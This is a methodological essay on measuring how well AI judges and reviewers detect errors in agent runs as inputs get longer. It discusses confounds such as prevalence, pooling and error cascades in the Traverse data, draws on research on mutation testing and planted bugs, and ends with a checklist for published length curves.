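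Comparing runs within one domain removes differences between domains, but longer runs may still come from harder tasks or from agents that got stuck. Rahman and colleagues also leave out failures with no single decisive mistake, which account for 50% of failed software runs in their larger collection, 43% in computer use and 28% in science. If such failures are more common in long runs, the remaining long runs are a more selective sample than the short ones.

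The number of wrong steps is another confound. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, about 14 times as often. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, about 11 times as often. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used to train their own judge, failed software runs averaged 2.8 wrong steps and failed computer-use runs averaged 7.5. A judge looking for the first mistake therefore has to choose among several real ones. An isolated planted error doesn't create that problem, so a curve based on such errors could easily have the wrong slope for Traverse.

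These ratios don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because they pool runs of different difficulty. Suppose 95% of runs have a 1% chance of error at every step and 5% have a 50% chance, and no mistake affects another. Across all runs, a step would still be about 16 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Many agent mistakes clearly do cause later ones, but the ratios may be large partly because of a minority of runs in which nearly everything went wrong.

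The paper includes its own example of pooling being misleading. Software agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it. Computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. With the domains combined, noticing a mistake appears to make recovery less likely, because most of the agents that noticed were doing computer use, where recovery is rare.

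Differences in prevalence, the share of runs that failed, can be mistaken for differences in detection. Rahman and colleagues report that judges recognise failed runs much better in computer use than in software repair, with best scores of 88% and 70%, although the runs are about equally long. They infer that detection doesn't depend on length. But the score is F1, which combines precision and the detection rate, and it rises when failures are more common. In Traverse, 75% of the computer-use runs failed, compared with 51% of the software-repair runs. A judge who called every run a failure would score 86% in computer use and 68% in software repair, so nearly all of the difference between the best scores comes from prevalence.

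Traverse also shows that rankings can change from one set of natural errors to another. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked second of the six judges at locating mistakes in computer use but fifth in software repair. Qwen 3.5 ranked third in software repair but last in computer use. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.3. A forecast for software agents should therefore use errors planted in software runs.

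An experimenter could test a forecast on Traverse by starting with its correct software and computer-use tasks, introducing mistakes while an agent is working, and letting the agent continue so that the errors can spread. The experimenter would forecast each judge's accuracy on the failed runs, separately by domain and agent, and subtract the accuracy of the best position rule in each length band. Three equal bands of the computer-use runs would contain about 180 runs each. At 30% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two bands is nearly five percentage points, so the test could detect a large error in the forecast slope but not a small one.

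### What planted bugs say about real ones

Software engineers have compared planted errors with natural ones since the 1990s. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small planted bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. It then counts how many mutants a set of automated tests detects. The tests correspond to the reviewer. If they detect real bugs in proportion to the mutants they detect, developers can use mutants to judge their tests without knowing which real bugs remain.

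Andrews (2005) concluded that machine-made mutants resemble real faults, while hand-planted faults seem harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews this work and adds that the mutants have to be carefully selected, and that hand-planted faults can make tests look worse than they are.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared sets of tests that differed only in whether they included a test that exposed it. For 73% of the bugs, adding that test also caught at least one more planted bug, or mutant. Of the other 95 bugs, 32 would have needed better or new types of mutant. For the remaining 63, no obvious type would have worked, and 37 of those involved a wrong or oversimplified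 algorithm. An experimenter who plants errors in reports should check what share of natural errors resembles none of the planted types.

Just and colleagues also found a moderate to strong correlation between detecting planted bugs and detecting real ones. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that the number of tests explained most of this correlation. A larger test set catches more bugs of both kinds, so the two scores rise together. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when they compared test sets of any size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when they compared only sets of the same size.

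Most mutants behaved unlike the real bug in the same program. Only about 1% had a similarity above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that the same tests detect both. But half of the real bugs had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Choosing tests by their mutant-detection scores still helped. Among the real bugs where the improvement was statistically significant, the top-scoring tenth of test sets beat random sets of the same size by an average of 11 points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs.

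Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, rejected the claim that test set size is a confound. Developers add tests to meet a goal, such as catching more planted bugs (mutants), rather than to reach a preset number of tests, so size is partly a result of that goal. Holding size fixed can remove part of the relationship the researcher wants to measure. Chen and colleagues recommend a multiple regression that includes both size and the planted-bug score.

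They also showed that the scoring itself can produce a low correlation. When the outcome is only whether a set of tests catches a bug, and the planted-bug scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8. That maximum drops to 0.58 if the sets catch the bug 10% or 90% of the time. For one bug, 23 of 6,068 tests could expose it, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of them 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then give a correlation of only 0.56.

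If long reports make reviewers hurry, holding the time per page fixed removes part of the effect that length has in practice. If reviewers catch nearly all the natural errors in short inputs and almost none in long ones, planted and natural scores will correlate weakly at both lengths, even if the planted scores are informative.

More realistic planted bugs seem to better predict whether tests will catch real ones. *IBIR* (2020) used written bug reports to decide what to plant and where. For 80 real bugs, the sets of tests that caught the real bug also caught significantly more of these planted bugs than the sets that missed it. With ordinary mutants, this held for only 21 real bugs. In an industrial study of almost 15 million mutants, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that planted bugs were coupled with serious real faults that developers later fixed.

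*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes a similarity measure, the Ochiai coefficient, that an experimenter could adapt for review. Let R be the number of reviewers who catch a natural error, P the number who catch a planted imitation of it, and B the number who catch both. The coefficient is

B / √(R × P)

If ten reviewers catch the natural error, eight catch the imitation and six catch both, the coefficient is 0.67. A set of planted errors with high coefficients at every input length would be a better basis for a forecast than a set whose errors only look realistic. Experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that matching the form of the errors may not be enough.

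Research on planted bugs gives some reason to expect that a reviewer who catches more planted errors will also catch more natural ones. It provides little evidence about how detection changes with length, because an automated test runs a program without reading it. A longer program therefore isn't harder for the test in the way that a longer report is harder for a reviewer.

### A checklist for published length curves

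Studies that claim to isolate the effect of length should use the same errors at every length. A study that only forecasts performance on real work can use different errors at each length, but it should not attribute any fall in detection to length.

| Question | Risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the same errors appear at every length? | Harder tasks or a different mix of errors may cause the fall |
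| Does the score count each error separately and require the reviewer to identify it? | Extra errors or stray flags can raise the score for long inputs |
| Do corrected twins give a false-alarm rate at each length? | Greater caution can look like a loss of ability |
| Does localisation have a position baseline in each length band? | Accuracy can fall because guessing gets harder |
| Do reviewers catch a middling share of the errors in short inputs? | The curve may be flat because the errors are too obvious or too obscure |
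| Does the study report the text before and after each error? | Position can pass for length |
| Does it use real surrounding work as well as unrelated filler? | The slope may depend on how easy the filler is to ignore |
| Are the instructions, error frequency and effort per page the same at every length? | Haste, hints or expectations can bend the curve |
| Does the study report how many inputs it discarded at each length? | The remaining long inputs may be unusually easy |
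| Do the error bars allow for repeated use of the same errors and documents? | The results look more certain than they are |
| Do the conclusions stay within the tested lengths? | Curves that fit equally well can diverge widely further on |
| Did the researchers compare the level, slope and ranking with those for natural errors in long work? | The curve may hold only for planted errors |
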